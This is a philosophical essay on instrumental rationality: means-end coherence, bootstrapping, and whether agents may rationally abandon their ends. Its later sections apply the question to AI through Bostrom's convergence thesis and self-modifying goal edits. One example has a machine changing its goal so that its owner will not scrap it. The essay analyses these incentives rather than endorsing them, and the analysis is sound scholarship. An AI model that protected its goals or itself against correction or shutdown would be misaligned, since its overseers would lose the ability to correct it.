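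Sylvan's objection from alienation is more serious. A factory worker might see no value in her work and make herself do it only for the pay. The more she treats her own movements as tools for getting something else, the more they resemble those of a puppet. Sylvan thinks that genuine requirements of rationality cannot demand this attitude. Similarly, someone who goes to the fridge for milk and can find no further explanation of why will either feel lost or turn out to have bizarre values. Explaining an action as done "in order to" get something therefore depends on there being some value for whose sake we act.

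Sylvan also argues from the value of rationality. Being rational always makes a state of mind better in some respect. But following the instrumental principle could have only instrumental value. That value disappears if the end is not achieved and adds nothing if it is, just as a good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine. So following the principle cannot be what makes an intention rational.

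These arguments lead Sylvan to disagree with Wallace, who thinks a theory of rationality should account for the cleverness people show in carrying out activities they do not value. Sylvan thinks such people show great practical skill, and perhaps reason well about facts, but do not show practical *rationality*. If Anna swims out of habit and does not value the race, registering promptly is no more rational than forgetting to register would have been.

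One can accept much of this and keep the definition. Sylvan is asking what makes an intention rational in a sense that does a person credit. The failure-based definition concerns only whether she has avoided one kind of fault, so it need not give Anna any credit for registering. Suppose two habitual swimmers both intend to enter a race, though neither values racing. One registers, and the other knows that she must but never does. Sylvan can say that the second is less skilful. But her attitudes will also seem to most people to clash in a way that the first swimmer's do not, and the definition was meant to describe this clash. A reader who wants to reserve "rational" for something more admirable could call the absence of this clash "practical competence" instead.

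The argument from value assumes that being means-rational makes an agent's state of mind better in some respect, and a defender of the definition should reject that premise. The madman who presses his button to start a nuclear war is means-rational, and it is far from obvious that this improves his state of mind at all. The factory worker needs her wages, believes that she must clock in to get them, and clocks in, so she has made no mistake about means. Her alienation is still a real misfortune, because she has to spend her days this way.

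Sylvan identifies a kind of case that the definition could easily miss. If you intend to respect your flatmate's privacy and believe that this involves knocking, you will knock. Knocking is what respecting her privacy consists in today, and you are not trying to produce as much respect for privacy as possible. An "end" that an agent is set on *bringing about* sounds like a result, such as a finished house. But if you intend to respect her privacy, believe that you must knock to do so, and walk straight in, you are incoherent in the familiar way. We should therefore count ways of acting, as well as results, as ends.

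### Only the important ends

Some philosophers who think that reason cannot assess ends still give the agent's own evaluations a role. *Practical Rationality and the Limits of Instrumentalism* (1996), a dissertation defending instrumentalism, counts an agent as rational if she takes efficient means to her *most important* ends. Nobody else may criticise her choice of ends, and the theory needs no account of what is really valuable. But it licenses her to pursue only the ends she herself deems most important, not every fleeting desire.

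This makes instrumentalism more attractive because it would let us criticise Anna for swimming out of habit when seeing her sister mattered far more to her. We cannot criticise her for that under the failure-based definition. But that definition counts something as an end only if the agent is set on it, so it excludes fleeting desires, such as the squash player's urge, without a test of importance.

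A test of importance would also exclude too many failures. We could not criticise the cyclist who rides past the bookstore on autopilot, since stopping there was probably not among her most important ends. The wanton might have no opinion about which of his ends are important, and then we could not criticise him for forgetting to phone his dealer. Watson points out that a desire can make someone think its object worthwhile only while the desire lasts. A theorist who relies on what the agent thinks important would also have to say which of her changing opinions counts. Importance is more useful for deciding which of two conflicting ends to give up than for deciding whether something is an end.

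### A role in planning

The wanton addict and the man with the batteries have ends because of the part those ends play in their planning. On a functional account, having an end requires nothing more, so an agent can have one without thinking anything good.

The AI forum post *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* gives a clear version of the idea. It uses "wanting" in what it calls the behaviorist sense, for a system that keeps turning back towards some target whatever obstacles it meets. We wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. But if a blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, it would be natural to talk about its goals. We could do so without assuming that it felt anything.

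But returning to a target is not enough, because a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom when someone pushes it. The marble has no beliefs about means, so it could never neglect one. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervening on a system to test whether it only appears to have a goal or has a mechanism that stores information about one and keeps it stable. We could try this on the radio man by hiding the radio. If he searches the cupboards, asks who moved it and comes back the next day to keep looking, he is keeping track of an end. If he loses interest as soon as it is gone, he was probably only responding to the sight of it.

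An agent that plans for several ends has to choose between them, but it can do so without judging which is better. The wanton addict settles conflicts by the strength of his desires, and a delivery firm's software may put urgent parcels first because a programmer gave them a higher number. If we called this ranking a kind of evaluation, every planner would evaluate its ends automatically, and a requirement that ends be evaluated would no longer exclude anything.

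Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, thinks that the word "goal" covers two very different things. Evolved creatures, he argues, have drives that persist across situations and are bound up with a sense of self and an impulse to stay alive, while digital systems have narrow, programmed targets and no desire for self-preservation. He uses this distinction to criticise the fear that AI systems will be selfish and domineering like us. He is right to warn that we can't infer from a system's having an end that it minds being switched off. But even if he is also right about present and future machines, a system could still plan towards a narrow target without any drive behind it, and could still leave out a step that it represents as necessary.

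### Can there be a goal without desire?

The same disagreement arose when Southan discussed the timing paper on LessWrong in 2025. The reader who brought up Gandhi wanted to reserve "terminal goal" for attachments like Gandhi's to avoiding murder, or a pure egoist's to his own pleasure. Southan agreed that these are terminal goals but defined the term more broadly, as any *non-instrumental* goal, one that an agent pursues only for its own sake. An egoist's attachment to his pleasure might have features that other non-instrumental goals lack, especially those of agents that feel no pleasure or pain. Southan admitted that he had not thought about how to build a system with such shallow goals, and claimed only that they are possible in principle.

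Pursuing something "for its own sake" can mean seeing something good in it, or just not pursuing it for the sake of anything else. Southan's definition requires only the second. Getting a saucer of mud could therefore be a terminal goal for the man in Anscombe's example, although she would have wanted to know what good he saw in it.

Another reader, Seth Herd, objected that Southan had imagined a goal that is not a desire, and that this removes what makes it a goal. Herd said that if he told his boss he had the goal of finishing a report but had no desire to finish it, he would be closer to lying than to stating a goal. He might mean that he would finish it if nothing he actually desired came up first, but then the goal would have only a little desire attached to it. Herd explained that the properties of a desire, as he meant the term, are mechanisms that make a system choose whatever it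 estimates will achieve the goal.

Herd's example is convincing, but it does not show that goals require *caring*. An employee who never plans to write the report, never opens the file and takes every distraction is not set on finishing it, and a functional account gives the same result. Suppose instead that she blocks out her mornings, chases colleagues for figures and works through lunch, but has no interest in the report or in what happens to her if it is late. She has the mechanisms Herd describes. In a human being we would look for a hidden motive, such as pride or fear, but if we found none, it would be strange to say that finishing the report had not been her goal.

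Herd and Southan may therefore disagree more about what the mechanisms behind a goal must do than about whether goals need desire. Herd thought these mechanisms would also stop an agent from deciding to abandon the goal, since the agent would then not achieve it. Southan, Ward and Semler deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Southan replied that Herd had found the issue that most needed elaboration, and said he had been working on a separate paper about it since late the previous year.

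## Why failing an end you do not value would be a fault

The madman intends to start a nuclear war, and he knows that he will start one only if he intends to press a certain button. Suppose that he still intends to start the war but does not intend to press the button. His attitudes conflict just as Anna's do when she neglects her form, even though the rest of us should hope that the conflict continues.

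He could become coherent by intending to press the button, which would be a catastrophe. He could give up his goal of starting the war, which would be wonderful because it would save lives, not because his attitudes would then match. Or he could come to believe, against all the evidence, that the war will start even if he doesn't press the button, which would make him coherent but mistaken. Once we have counted the lives and weighed the evidence, it is not obvious that coherence is a further reason for any of these changes.

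Anna's case raises the same question on a smaller scale, because she intends out of habit to swim in a race she sees nothing good in. The madman may think that a nuclear war would be splendid, in which case he is at least failing by his own values. Anna is not failing by hers, so an explanation of the fault could apply to him but not to her.

### Creating reasons by deciding

The simplest explanation is that having an end gives a person a reason to take the means to it, and that the madman is ignoring this reason. Darwall rejected this explanation in Jo's case. Philosophers now call his worry "bootstrapping", as if people could lift themselves by their own bootstraps. Raz uses the example of a would-be murderer, and the objection runs as follows:

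1. If a person has an end, this gives her some reason to take the means to it.
2. People can adopt an end simply by deciding on it.
3. Someone could decide to kill an innocent man, and buying poison could be a means to killing him.
4. So someone could give herself a reason to buy poison simply by deciding to kill him.
5. Nobody can give herself a reason to buy poison in this way.
6. So having an end does not always give a person a reason to take the means.

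A defender of premise 1 can deny premise 5. Perhaps the murderer has a reason to buy poison, but other reasons outweigh it so heavily that mentioning it sounds absurd. Raz replies that she doesn't have even a slight reason.

In his reply to critics, Raz says he used murder cases only as a vivid illustration of a deeper problem. The fact that a tree leans north gives him no reason to go north, and he asks how his intention to go north could give him one. The intention makes him more likely to go without making going more worthwhile. Someone who accepts that the murderer has a tiny reason still has to explain why a decision, which is just another fact about a person, should count in favour of anything.

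The wide-scope reading seems to avoid the problem, because it forbids a combination of attitudes without requiring the madman to intend to press the button. But if we add that he has a *reason* to satisfy the requirement, the problem may return. If his belief stays fixed, he would have a reason either to give up the war or to press the button. Raz argues that people have reason to do whatever would bring them into line with their reasons. Pressing the button would do that, so the madman has a reason to press it. He also has reasons to give up the war instead, but the wide-scope reading was supposed to leave him with no reason to press at all.

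John Broome answered with the case of a man who has reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon. The man could avoid hunger by eating the lunch in front of him or by killing himself, and Broome thinks he plainly has no reason to kill himself. Raz replied that the man may have such a reason, though one too weak to be worth mentioning. But a defender of premise 1 can say the same about the poison. Raz can make this reply only because his case against premise 1 rests on the example of the leaning tree, not the murderer.

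Another difficulty arises if the madman *cannot* give up his intention or his belief. He can then satisfy the requirement only by intending to press the button. Many philosophers accept that if we ought to do something, we ought to do whatever is necessary for it. On this principle, if the madman ought to be coherent, he ought to intend to press the button.

One can avoid both difficulties by denying that people always have reason to do what rationality requires. By 2005, Broome had stopped claiming that they do. According to Raz, Broome now used "requirement" in its everyday sense, in which even an unsound system of rules can require things. This view keeps the wide-scope formula without the bootstrapping, but it does not explain why the madman should care what rationality requires.

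### Why be rational at all?

If we ought to be coherent, there should be some reason to be coherent. In 2005, Niko Kolodny asked what that reason could be.

Coherence can be a good habit without everyone having a reason to be coherent in every case. A habit of locking the front door is worth having, for example, but that gives nobody a reason to lock it when the children are outside without a key. Kolodny also doubted that a disposition to be coherent makes people more likely to do what they have reason to do, since they can become coherent by changing the wrong attitude. A reason to be coherent would also have to bear on beliefs and intentions at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is awkward because reasons for a belief show that it is likely to be true, whereas reasons for an action show that it would achieve or respect something of value.

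Several philosophers have tried to explain why failing an end you do not value would be a fault. Jonathan Way points out that an intention uses mental resources, since we monitor our progress and stay ready to take the next step. If we do not intend the means, these resources are wasted. This applies to Anna even if she does not value the race, but it makes her fault a minor inefficiency. In the madman's case, we should be glad that he is wasting his attention.

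Michael Bratman appeals instead to self-governance. He thinks we have a reason to govern ourselves, and that whenever someone is incoherent, they are failing to do so. It seems strange, though, that the madman would gain something worthwhile if he brought himself to press the button. Bratman could say the gain is real but the deaths outweigh it. He would have more trouble with the habitual swimmer, who does not obviously govern herself any better by registering for a race she sees no point in.

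Alex Worsnip suggests that coherence gives us reasons about how to *deliberate*. When the madman considers what to do, he should treat it as off limits to keep his end and his belief without intending to press. This reason does not favour pressing over giving up the war, and it does not depend on whether anyone values the end. Worsnip thinks it is simply fitting to deliberate this way, and he does not derive the reason from anything more basic. His view will satisfy people who already find coherence compelling, but probably not those who share Kolodny's doubts.

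Kolodny himself thinks the authority of coherence is only apparent. An incoherent person can usually notice her incoherence and work out which of her attitudes has to change. Once she has, she will think she has reason to make that change. When we tell her that rationality requires it, we are reminding her of what she already believes about her reasons, and she may be wrong about them.

This is sensible advice for the habitual swimmer. If she thinks she has no reason to race, pointing out her incoherence should lead her to drop the race. But suppose a woman knows she ought to give up her plan to kill her boss, believes the plan requires poisoning the office coffee, and forms the intention to poison it. According to the encyclopedia, she has gone against her own judgement and yet seems to have put *something* right. Kolodny's account cannot explain what, because she made the wrong change by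 her own standards.

### Explaining the fault by other reasons

Perhaps we do not need a reason to be coherent, because an incoherent person is always going against some other reason. Benjamin Kiesewetter, Kolodny and Errol Lord defend this view. It works well for the madman, who ought not to intend a nuclear war in the first place.

To cover everyone, the view needs a general argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a simple one. Suppose that Anna's belief about registering is well supported and that there is nothing wrong with her intending to race. The argument then goes:

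1. If there is nothing wrong with intending to race, she ought to intend it.
2. If she ought to intend to race, she ought to race.
3. If she ought to race, and ought to believe that she will race only if she intends to register, she ought to intend to register.
4. So she ought to intend to register, and she is failing to do so.

If the argument is sound, every incoherent person has a belief or end she ought not to have, or lacks an intention she ought to have.

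Step 1 is false of optional ends, such as Anna's race, which her reasons permit but do not require. If a defender replies that her reasons do require her to race once she has decided to, then her decision has created a reason, and the leaning tree is a problem again.

Step 3 depends on the idea that "ought" carries over from an end to the necessary means. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter invented a counterexample called Professor Procrastinate. He ought to review a book, and to do so he must accept the invitation. But if he accepts, he will almost certainly never write the review, so it seems that he ought to decline. Kiesewetter's *Instrumental Normativity* (2015) defends the idea against cases like this. If Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, and also ought to decline, then he cannot do everything he ought to do. Kiesewetter counts this heavily against the counterexample.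 White replies in *Transmission Failures* (2016) that the defence fails because it relies on principles that are not acceptable without qualification, including the principle that a person can always do together all the things she ought to do.

A more careful argument avoids the claim that permissible ends are compulsory. If Anna does not intend to register, she ought to realise this and so believe that she will not race. Continuing to intend to race is then pointless and has some disadvantage. She would do better to intend neither to race nor to register than to intend to race without intending to register. So her current combination of intentions is not the one she ought to have.

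This account of Anna's afternoon is attractive because it applies whether or not she values the race. But it requires that people always ought to know what they do *not* intend, which is doubtful. It also explains what is wrong with being incoherent better than it explains what is right about becoming coherent. If the madman forms the intention to press, the clash disappears, but he goes against all the reasons that count most.

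One could say that the madman has met a necessary condition for having the attitudes he ought to have, since nobody can have all the right attitudes while being incoherent. Similarly, someone who ought to post a letter also ought to post it or burn it, which she does by burning it. But this makes requirements too easy to satisfy. If Anna ought to intend to register, then she also ought either to intend to register or to be incoherent, and she satisfies that by staying on the sofa.

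### Whether means need a norm for ends

Korsgaard argued in her 1997 paper that people are required to take the means to their ends only if there are also norms that direct them to adopt certain ends. This conflicts with the view that reason concerns only means.

The argument builds on her view that willing an end is a commitment and not just being moved by a desire. She described this commitment as giving oneself a law, which people break if they do not take the means to the end. But people can give themselves such a law only if they regard the end as good and think there is a reason to pursue it. A norm about means therefore requires norms about which ends are worth willing.

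Korsgaard can explain why the madman seems to fail by his own standards, since he has committed himself to war. The implications of her conclusion are less clear if the norms for ends forbid his end. Kant, whose view she was developing, mentioned a doctor who wants to heal a patient and a poisoner who wants to kill his victim. Either would be incoherent in the same way if he did not intend the necessary means. If norms for ends gave the instrumental norm all its authority, we would expect it to bind the doctor but not the poisoner.

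Anna, the habitual swimmer, is a more direct problem for Korsgaard's account. If Wallace is right that cleverness in pursuing ends one does not value is a kind of instrumental rationality, then people can also lack that kind of rationality. But Anna has not prescribed the race to herself as something good, so on Korsgaard's account she seems to have no law to break.

Korsgaard also argued, without appealing to the value of the end, that someone who is always stopped by dread or dullness never really wills anything, and so does not exist as an agent. Critics, including Kolodny, reply that this is a reason not to fail *all the time*. Anna can neglect one form and still be an agent, and so can the madman if he leaves one button alone.

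### A norm with no further ground

In *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, Hubin (2001) defends the kind of view that Korsgaard attacked. His instrumentalist, whom he calls a Humean, bases a person's reasons on her desires, values or similar attitudes, and appeals to no other reasons. Critics complain that this view has "its feet firmly planted in the air". They say it may explain how reasons for an end become reasons for the means, but there must first be reasons for the end.

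Hubin answers that the critics have misunderstood what the theory is for. A distinction in the encyclopedia helps explain how they could have. The instrumentalist can claim that there is a reason to do whatever would help satisfy the agent's desires. The desire is then the source of the reason and needs no prior reason. If she claimed only that reasons pass from one action to another, there would indeed be nothing to pass on.

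Hubin also considers Korsgaard's charge that nobody could violate such a norm. In *The Little Prince*, a king who wants perfect obedience commands only what will happen anyway. He agrees to command a sunset, but only at about twenty to eight that evening, when the sun will set anyway. If an agent's desires were whatever her behaviour displayed, the instrumentalist's norm would likewise require only what she already does.

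Hubin illustrates this with Arnold, who pays a dollar to enter each room at a spa. He goes from the Jacuzzi to the sauna, to the swimming pool, and back to the Jacuzzi. He has spent three dollars to return to where he started, and he has had a lovely evening. An economist's "money pump", who pays a dollar each time to trade goods in a circle, behaves the same way, yet we call him irrational. We can distinguish the two only if we know something about their preferences besides what they do. Hubin concludes that the mistake is to define preferences by behaviour, which an instrumentalist need not do.

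Lewis Carroll's story about Achilles and the Tortoise gives some independent support to the idea that the norm needs no ground. The Tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but refuses to draw the conclusion. Achilles adds the premise that if the first premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts this too but still refuses, however many such premises Achilles adds. Suppose we try to cure Anna by giving her the further end of being instrumentally rational. If her trouble is that she does not take the means to her ends, she will not take the means to this one either. Peter Railton infers that instrumental rationality cannot be just another end that a sceptic might give up, and adds that anyone who asks what rationality would do for them is already committed to it.

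But a sceptic who accepts all this may regard taking means as a capacity she has, not as one of her ends, and still wonder why she should use it today. The regress shows that some norms must operate without our first adopting them, but not that these norms have authority over us.

Hubin's position also does not quite provide what the failure-based definition needs. On his view, the madman has a reason to press the button if he wants a nuclear war more than anything. Some instrumentalists will accept this, since he did not create the desire by deciding to have it. But the habitual swimmer may have no desire or value behind her end that could give her a reason to register. The instrumentalist could count bare intentions among the attitudes that give reasons, but premise 2 of the bootstrapping objection would then apply to her case.

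### Raz's myth and two replies

For Raz, whether people have a reason to take a means does not depend on the ends they happen to have. Annabel cares only about her career, and feeding her two-year-old is not among her ends. She still has a reason to feed the child, and it would make no sense to say that she has no reason to buy food. Raz calls reasons like this *facilitative*, because they are reasons to make something worthwhile possible. The would-be murderer has no reason to buy poison, even though murder is among his ends.

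According to Raz, we feel that we must take the means to our ends because we usually think those ends are worth pursuing. A sick woman has reason to take her medicine because the illness threatens her health, not because getting well is her goal. Goals can make some difference to what we have reason to do. A collector may have reason to buy a rare stamp when no one else does, but only if stamp collecting is worthwhile.

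Raz traces incoherence about means to our general capacity to respond to reasons, so he calls the idea of a separate, instrumental kind of rationality a myth. He also denies that a contradiction among our beliefs is in itself a reason to change anything. The contradiction shows that at least one of the beliefs is false, but often not which one, so we might give up a true belief and keep the false one. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* treats his objections as special cases of Kolodny's broader worries about coherence.

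Raz's point about contradictions is a problem for an explanation that would otherwise fit the habitual swimmer well. Wallace suggested that the fault lies in the incoherent person's beliefs. She believes that she can race, that she can race only if she intends to register, and that she does not intend to register. These beliefs conflict whether or not the race is worthwhile. Raz replies that the false belief is fairly harmless. Someone who wrongly thinks she can do something will often waste effort on it, but Anna is making no effort.

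Schroeder, in *Instrumental Mythology*, objects that Raz's conclusion follows from a claim he hardly argues for. If ends never give reasons, then no reasons come from having ends, but whether ends give reasons is the point at issue. Raz accepts that his argument is indirect. He thinks the natural way to show that ends do not give reasons is to show that there is no good case for thinking they do.

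Sobel (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet*, doubts that a kind of rationality can be shown to be a myth just by finding the same mistakes elsewhere. He compares instrumental rationality to the validity of an argument, which we can check without knowing whether the premises are true. Experts agree more about validity than about truth, and people likewise agree more about what someone should do given her ends than about which ends are worth having.

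Sobel also describes a case much like Anna's. You think it is crazy to go to a party, but you decide to go anyway. If you are going, you should bring beer, and you forget it. You have made a practical mistake, although you have not neglected anything valuable, or even anything you thought valuable. Saying that you *treated* the party as valuable in deciding to go seems only to restate that going was your end. Raz can call your lapse a malfunction, and that seems right, but it is hard to see how it could be a failure to respond to reasons when you thought you had none.

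### Grading without commanding

On a deflationary reading, calling someone instrumentally rational only describes or grades her. Philippa Foot observed that a rule of etiquette can apply to a person who has no reason to follow it. A guest who eats with his fingers at a formal dinner breaks the rule whether or not the rule matters. On this reading, the madman at his button would likewise fall short of a standard, but nothing would follow about what he should do.

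The standard need not be arbitrary. John Brunero has proposed that incoherence guarantees that at least one of a person's attitudes will be unsuccessful. A belief succeeds if it is true, and an intention succeeds if the person carries it out. As long as Anna does not intend to register, either her belief about registering is false or her intention to race will fail. This explains why we call the combination a fault, and the explanation does not depend on whether the race is any good or whether Anna thinks it is.

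Schroeder objects to Raz's version of the deflationary view that if the capacity for rationality is valuable, it seems that each failure of it must be bad, that we have a reason to avoid each failure, and so that we have a reason to take the means to our ends. Raz denies that the value of a capacity makes each failure of it bad. Being able to swim or play chess is valuable, but not every swim or game has value. He concludes that there is no value in being rational about the means to a murder.

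If we accept this, we can no longer advise people by pointing out their incoherence. When we tell Anna that her attitudes clash, she can agree and ask why she should care. We can answer only by giving her a reason to race, a reason to stop intending to, or some practical reason such as Way's point about wasted attention. Most people feel they must change something once they acknowledge such a clash, and the deflationist has to attribute this feeling to training or to their usual belief that their ends are worthwhile. That explanation is plausible for Anna on a normal day, but less so for the guest without the beer, who feels he must change something even though he thinks the whole evening is a mistake.

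If "instrumentally rational" is merely a grade, philosophers who hold that instrumental rationality is the whole of practical reason would lose more. They often treat its authority as obvious and ask what could give morality a similar authority, but a grade has no authority that could serve as the model. Someone who did well by this standard and ignored every other would still have no answer about what to do.

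The failure-based definition can survive these losses because it specifies when an agent is instrumentally rational, not why anyone should be. But a theorist who adopts it on the deflationary reading would need a separate argument to claim either that a rational agent has reason to take the means to its ends or that it has reason to keep those ends.

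## When the agent drops or changes its end

At noon, with five hours left to register, Anna decides not to race and never fills in the form. She has committed no means-end failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* notes that dropping the end is one way to satisfy the wide-scope requirement.

Anna cannot escape means-end failure by dropping just any end. Filling in the form may also be one of her ends, but only for the sake of racing. If she drops that end and still intends to race, she is still not taking the means to racing. The question of whether agents may drop their ends freely is therefore about ends they do not hold for the sake of anything else, which writers on AI call final or terminal goals.

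These writers care about the question because of Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones, because some things are useful for almost any purpose. Bostrom's examples include staying in existence, acquiring resources and keeping one's present goals. An agent is more likely to act on its present goals next year if it still has them then, so it seems to have a reason to protect them now. In a stock illustration, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, and he refuses because he foresees the killings. Bostrom allowed for exceptions, such as an agent whose final goals concern its own motives, or one that others would treat better if its goals changed.

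### The timing argument

According to *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent violates means-rationality only if, at some time, it has an end and fails to take a means that the end requires.
2. Until an agent abandons an end, it can take every means that the end requires of it.
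3. Once the agent has abandoned the end, it no longer has it, so the end no longer requires anything of it.
4. So an agent can abandon an end without ever having an end and failing to take a required means to it.
5. So means-rationality does not require agents to keep their ends.
6. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality.
7. So the thesis does not show that a rational agent must keep its ends.

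Gandhi plainly has a better reason to refuse the pill than efficiency, since he thinks murder is wrong. Step 6 can't rely on that belief, because Bostrom meant his thesis to apply to any superintelligence. He also paired it with the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A defender of the thesis therefore can't assume that the agent has moral beliefs, or that there are moral truths for it to discover.

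People can also have reasons of self-interest to keep a goal. Southan imagines the last human on earth giving up her goal of having consistent values and adopting inconsistent ones. If consistency was good for her, she has made a mistake about her own well-being, but not an instrumental mistake. A machine with no well-being could not make even the mistake about well-being.

Southan concludes only that abandoning a goal is not irrational, and does not predict that AI systems will abandon theirs. Southan agrees that keeping a goal is usually instrumentally rational, because it normally makes the agent more likely to achieve it. Critics have still found the argument hard to accept, and most of their objections concern step 2.

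### Marian and the button

Marian's goal is to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She paints all day, does not press the button, and wakes up with no interest in the wall. According to the timing argument, she was never irrational, because she painted while she had the goal and stopped only once she had lost it.

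According to the delay objection, Marian went wrong on the first day, when she decided not to press. She still wanted a blue wall then, and she knowingly did something that would leave it half finished.

Southan, Ward and Semler concede that it is normally irrational to ensure now that one will later lack the means to achieve one's goal. If Marian had poured away the rest of her paint on the first evening, she would have been irrational, because she would have woken up with a goal she could not achieve. But they make an exception when the "means" she gets rid of is the goal itself. Any failure that results from abandoning the goal must come after she has abandoned it, when she no longer has that goal to fail at.

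One critic answers that this reply is wrong about means-irrationality, which consists in not taking a necessary means rather than in failing to achieve the end. Marian could see on the first day that the wall would not get painted unless she kept her goal. Keeping it was therefore a necessary means, and she still had the goal when she declined to take that means.

The critic is right about Marian if we use the failure-based definition. Her case fits the formula for means-end coherence exactly:

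R [ (I(paint) and B(paint only if I(press))) → I(press) ]

On the first evening Marian intends to paint the wall and believes that she will do so only if she intends to press the button, but she does not intend to press it. This violates the requirement regardless of how pressing would help. Ignoring a different button that locked the paint store against thieves would violate it in the same way. The definition does not depend on whether she achieves her ends, so even if she fails at nothing on the second day, that does not rule out a failure on the first.

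However, the critic's answer does not cover every way of abandoning an end. Suppose Marian looks at the half-blue wall on the first evening and decides she liked it better white. She no longer intends to paint it, so nothing calls for pressing the button. The critic would have to find an earlier moment when she still intended to paint the wall but had also chosen to drop that intention, and there need not be one. Marian gives up the intention in deciding against painting the wall, rather than making that decision beforehand in order to get rid of the intention.

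A machine that edits its own goals may be different. Suppose it has to find a file, open it and change a line. Until it saves the file, it still has the old goal, and if it believes the edit will prevent that goal from being achieved, it is in Marian's original position. The timing argument therefore seems to work for changes of mind, but not for changes that an agent brings about by acting while it still has the old end. This is a problem for the argument because people who worry about self-modifying machines often have the second kind of change in mind.

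Even a change of mind may violate some other norm. Michael Bratman stresses that plans are useful partly because we do not reopen them at every opportunity. John Broome proposes that, roughly, an intention should persist unless the person reconsiders it or something else cancels it. Marian might violate Broome's requirement if she simply forgot about the wall overnight, but she would satisfy it by reconsidering the colour. Such a requirement concerns an agent's attitudes at different times, whereas means-end coherence concerns attitudes she has at the same time, so the failure-based definition does not include any rule about persistence.

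### The goal and *her* goal

Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons this goal. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines.

A critic of the timing argument asked how the agent could abandon the goal she had on Monday without violating it. Suppose that on Monday she counts the occasions on which she will be offered cake and not eat it. There will be none if she keeps the goal and one if she abandons it, so she should keep it.

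Southan replied that the number of failures is zero in both cases. Ronya fails on Tuesday if we judge her by "the goal", but she never fails by "her goal". The critic counts failures by starting with the goal and asking what would fulfil it, which illustrates why Southan, Ward and Semler call this kind of objection "goal-first". We can instead start with the agent and ask whether she is doing right by the goals she has.

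The answer seems to depend on what exactly the agent wants. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit pointed out that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone who wants to swim when she gets to the beach may want this only if she still feels like swimming then. Most people's plans to eat cake are like this. On Monday, Ronya would probably not mind the thought of neither wanting nor eating cake on Tuesday. If so, she loses nothing by abandoning her goal, even by the standards she held on Monday. Southan admitted that cake was not the best example for the argument.

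Many ends are not conditional on the agent's continuing to hold them. A mother who is set on her son's finishing school wants him to finish even if she stops caring about it. If she learned that a medicine would make her indifferent to his education, she would count this as a danger to his education. She wants him to graduate, and her own record of successes and failures is not part of that end.

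Southan could accept all this and still ask when the mother is irrational. A person's end may go unfulfilled after she has lost it or died, without her being irrational at any time. So the goal-first objection is not enough on its own. It shows that abandoning an end can be a loss by the standard of that end, but we still need the delay objection to identify a time when the agent has the end, foresees the loss, and neglects to prevent it.

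The mother's case also bears on a challenge that Southan put to defenders of goal preservation. Ally is an altruist who treats everyone's interests exactly as her own, Egon wants only to satisfy his own interests, and an AI has the terminal goal of destroying buildings. Southan wanted anyone who claimed that Ally and Egon should protect their goals to explain why, and doubted that any explanation would be convincing. One explanation is that Ally's future concern for other people is a means to their being looked after. The AI's future interest in destruction is likewise a means to fewer buildings, so the explanation does not depend on any special human attachment to goals.

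### Two ways of scoring the future

People who build AI systems often describe an agent by what it maximises, and the dispute about Ronya can be put in these terms. Let sₜ be the state of the world at time t, and let Vₜ be a function that scores states by the end that the agent has at time t. V₀ is the function for the end that it has now. If we leave uncertainty aside, an agent could choose whatever maximises either of these sums:

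Σₜ V₀(sₜ)

Σₜ Vₜ(sₜ)

Using V₀ in the sum means judging the whole future by the end the agent has today, while using Vₜ means judging each moment by the end the agent has then.

Suppose a machine can make either 10 paperclips or 10 cakes on each of two days. On the first day, its end is to make paperclips. After that day's work, it can keep this end or switch to the end of making cakes. Each paperclip scores 1 by the paperclip end, and each cake scores 1 by the cake end.

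| How the machine scores its options | Keep paperclips | Switch to cakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both days by today's end | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Each day by the end it has that day | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| The first day only | 10 | 10 |

A machine that scores both days by today's end will keep that end. A machine that uses the end it has on each day is indifferent in this example, but small changes would give it a strong preference. If it could switch to wanting grains of sand on a beach that had a million of them, switching would score 1,000,010. In general, such a machine has an incentive to acquire ends very easy to achieve. One critic of the timing argument found this strange, and said he knew of no formal description of an agent that was neither protective of its goals nor eager to replace them with easier ones.

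Scoring by today's end does not always favour keeping it. Suppose that the factory's owner will scrap any machine that still wants to make paperclips on the second day. A machine that wanted cakes would survive, and would make 3 paperclips to hold the cake boxes shut. Keeping the end would then score 10 and switching would score 13. Or the change may make no difference to what the machine does. If its end is to make paperclips without killing anyone, and it will never be in a position where killing would help it make more, it loses nothing by dropping the part about killing. (Its neighbours might take a different view.)

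Southan rejects both sums as descriptions of the argument. Southan suggests that an agent could judge the whole future by its current goal but, because it will not have this goal later, treat later failures to achieve it as irrelevant. We can test this on the paperclip machine. If we count the paperclips it makes *while it wants them*, keeping the end scores 20 and switching scores 10, so it should keep the end. To get Southan's result, we have to count only shortfalls, meaning paperclips that it wanted and could have made but did not. It then scores zero whether it keeps the end or switches.

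The failure-based definition works in much the same way. But it would be a mistake to treat the absence of failure as something for an agent to *maximise*. A machine that tried to minimise its expected shortfalls would have an incentive to drop every difficult end, and ultimately all its ends, since an agent with no ends has no shortfalls. Southan's argument does not imply that rational agents would do this. Southan claims only that abandoning a goal dissatisfies nothing, and allows that it may satisfy nothing either.

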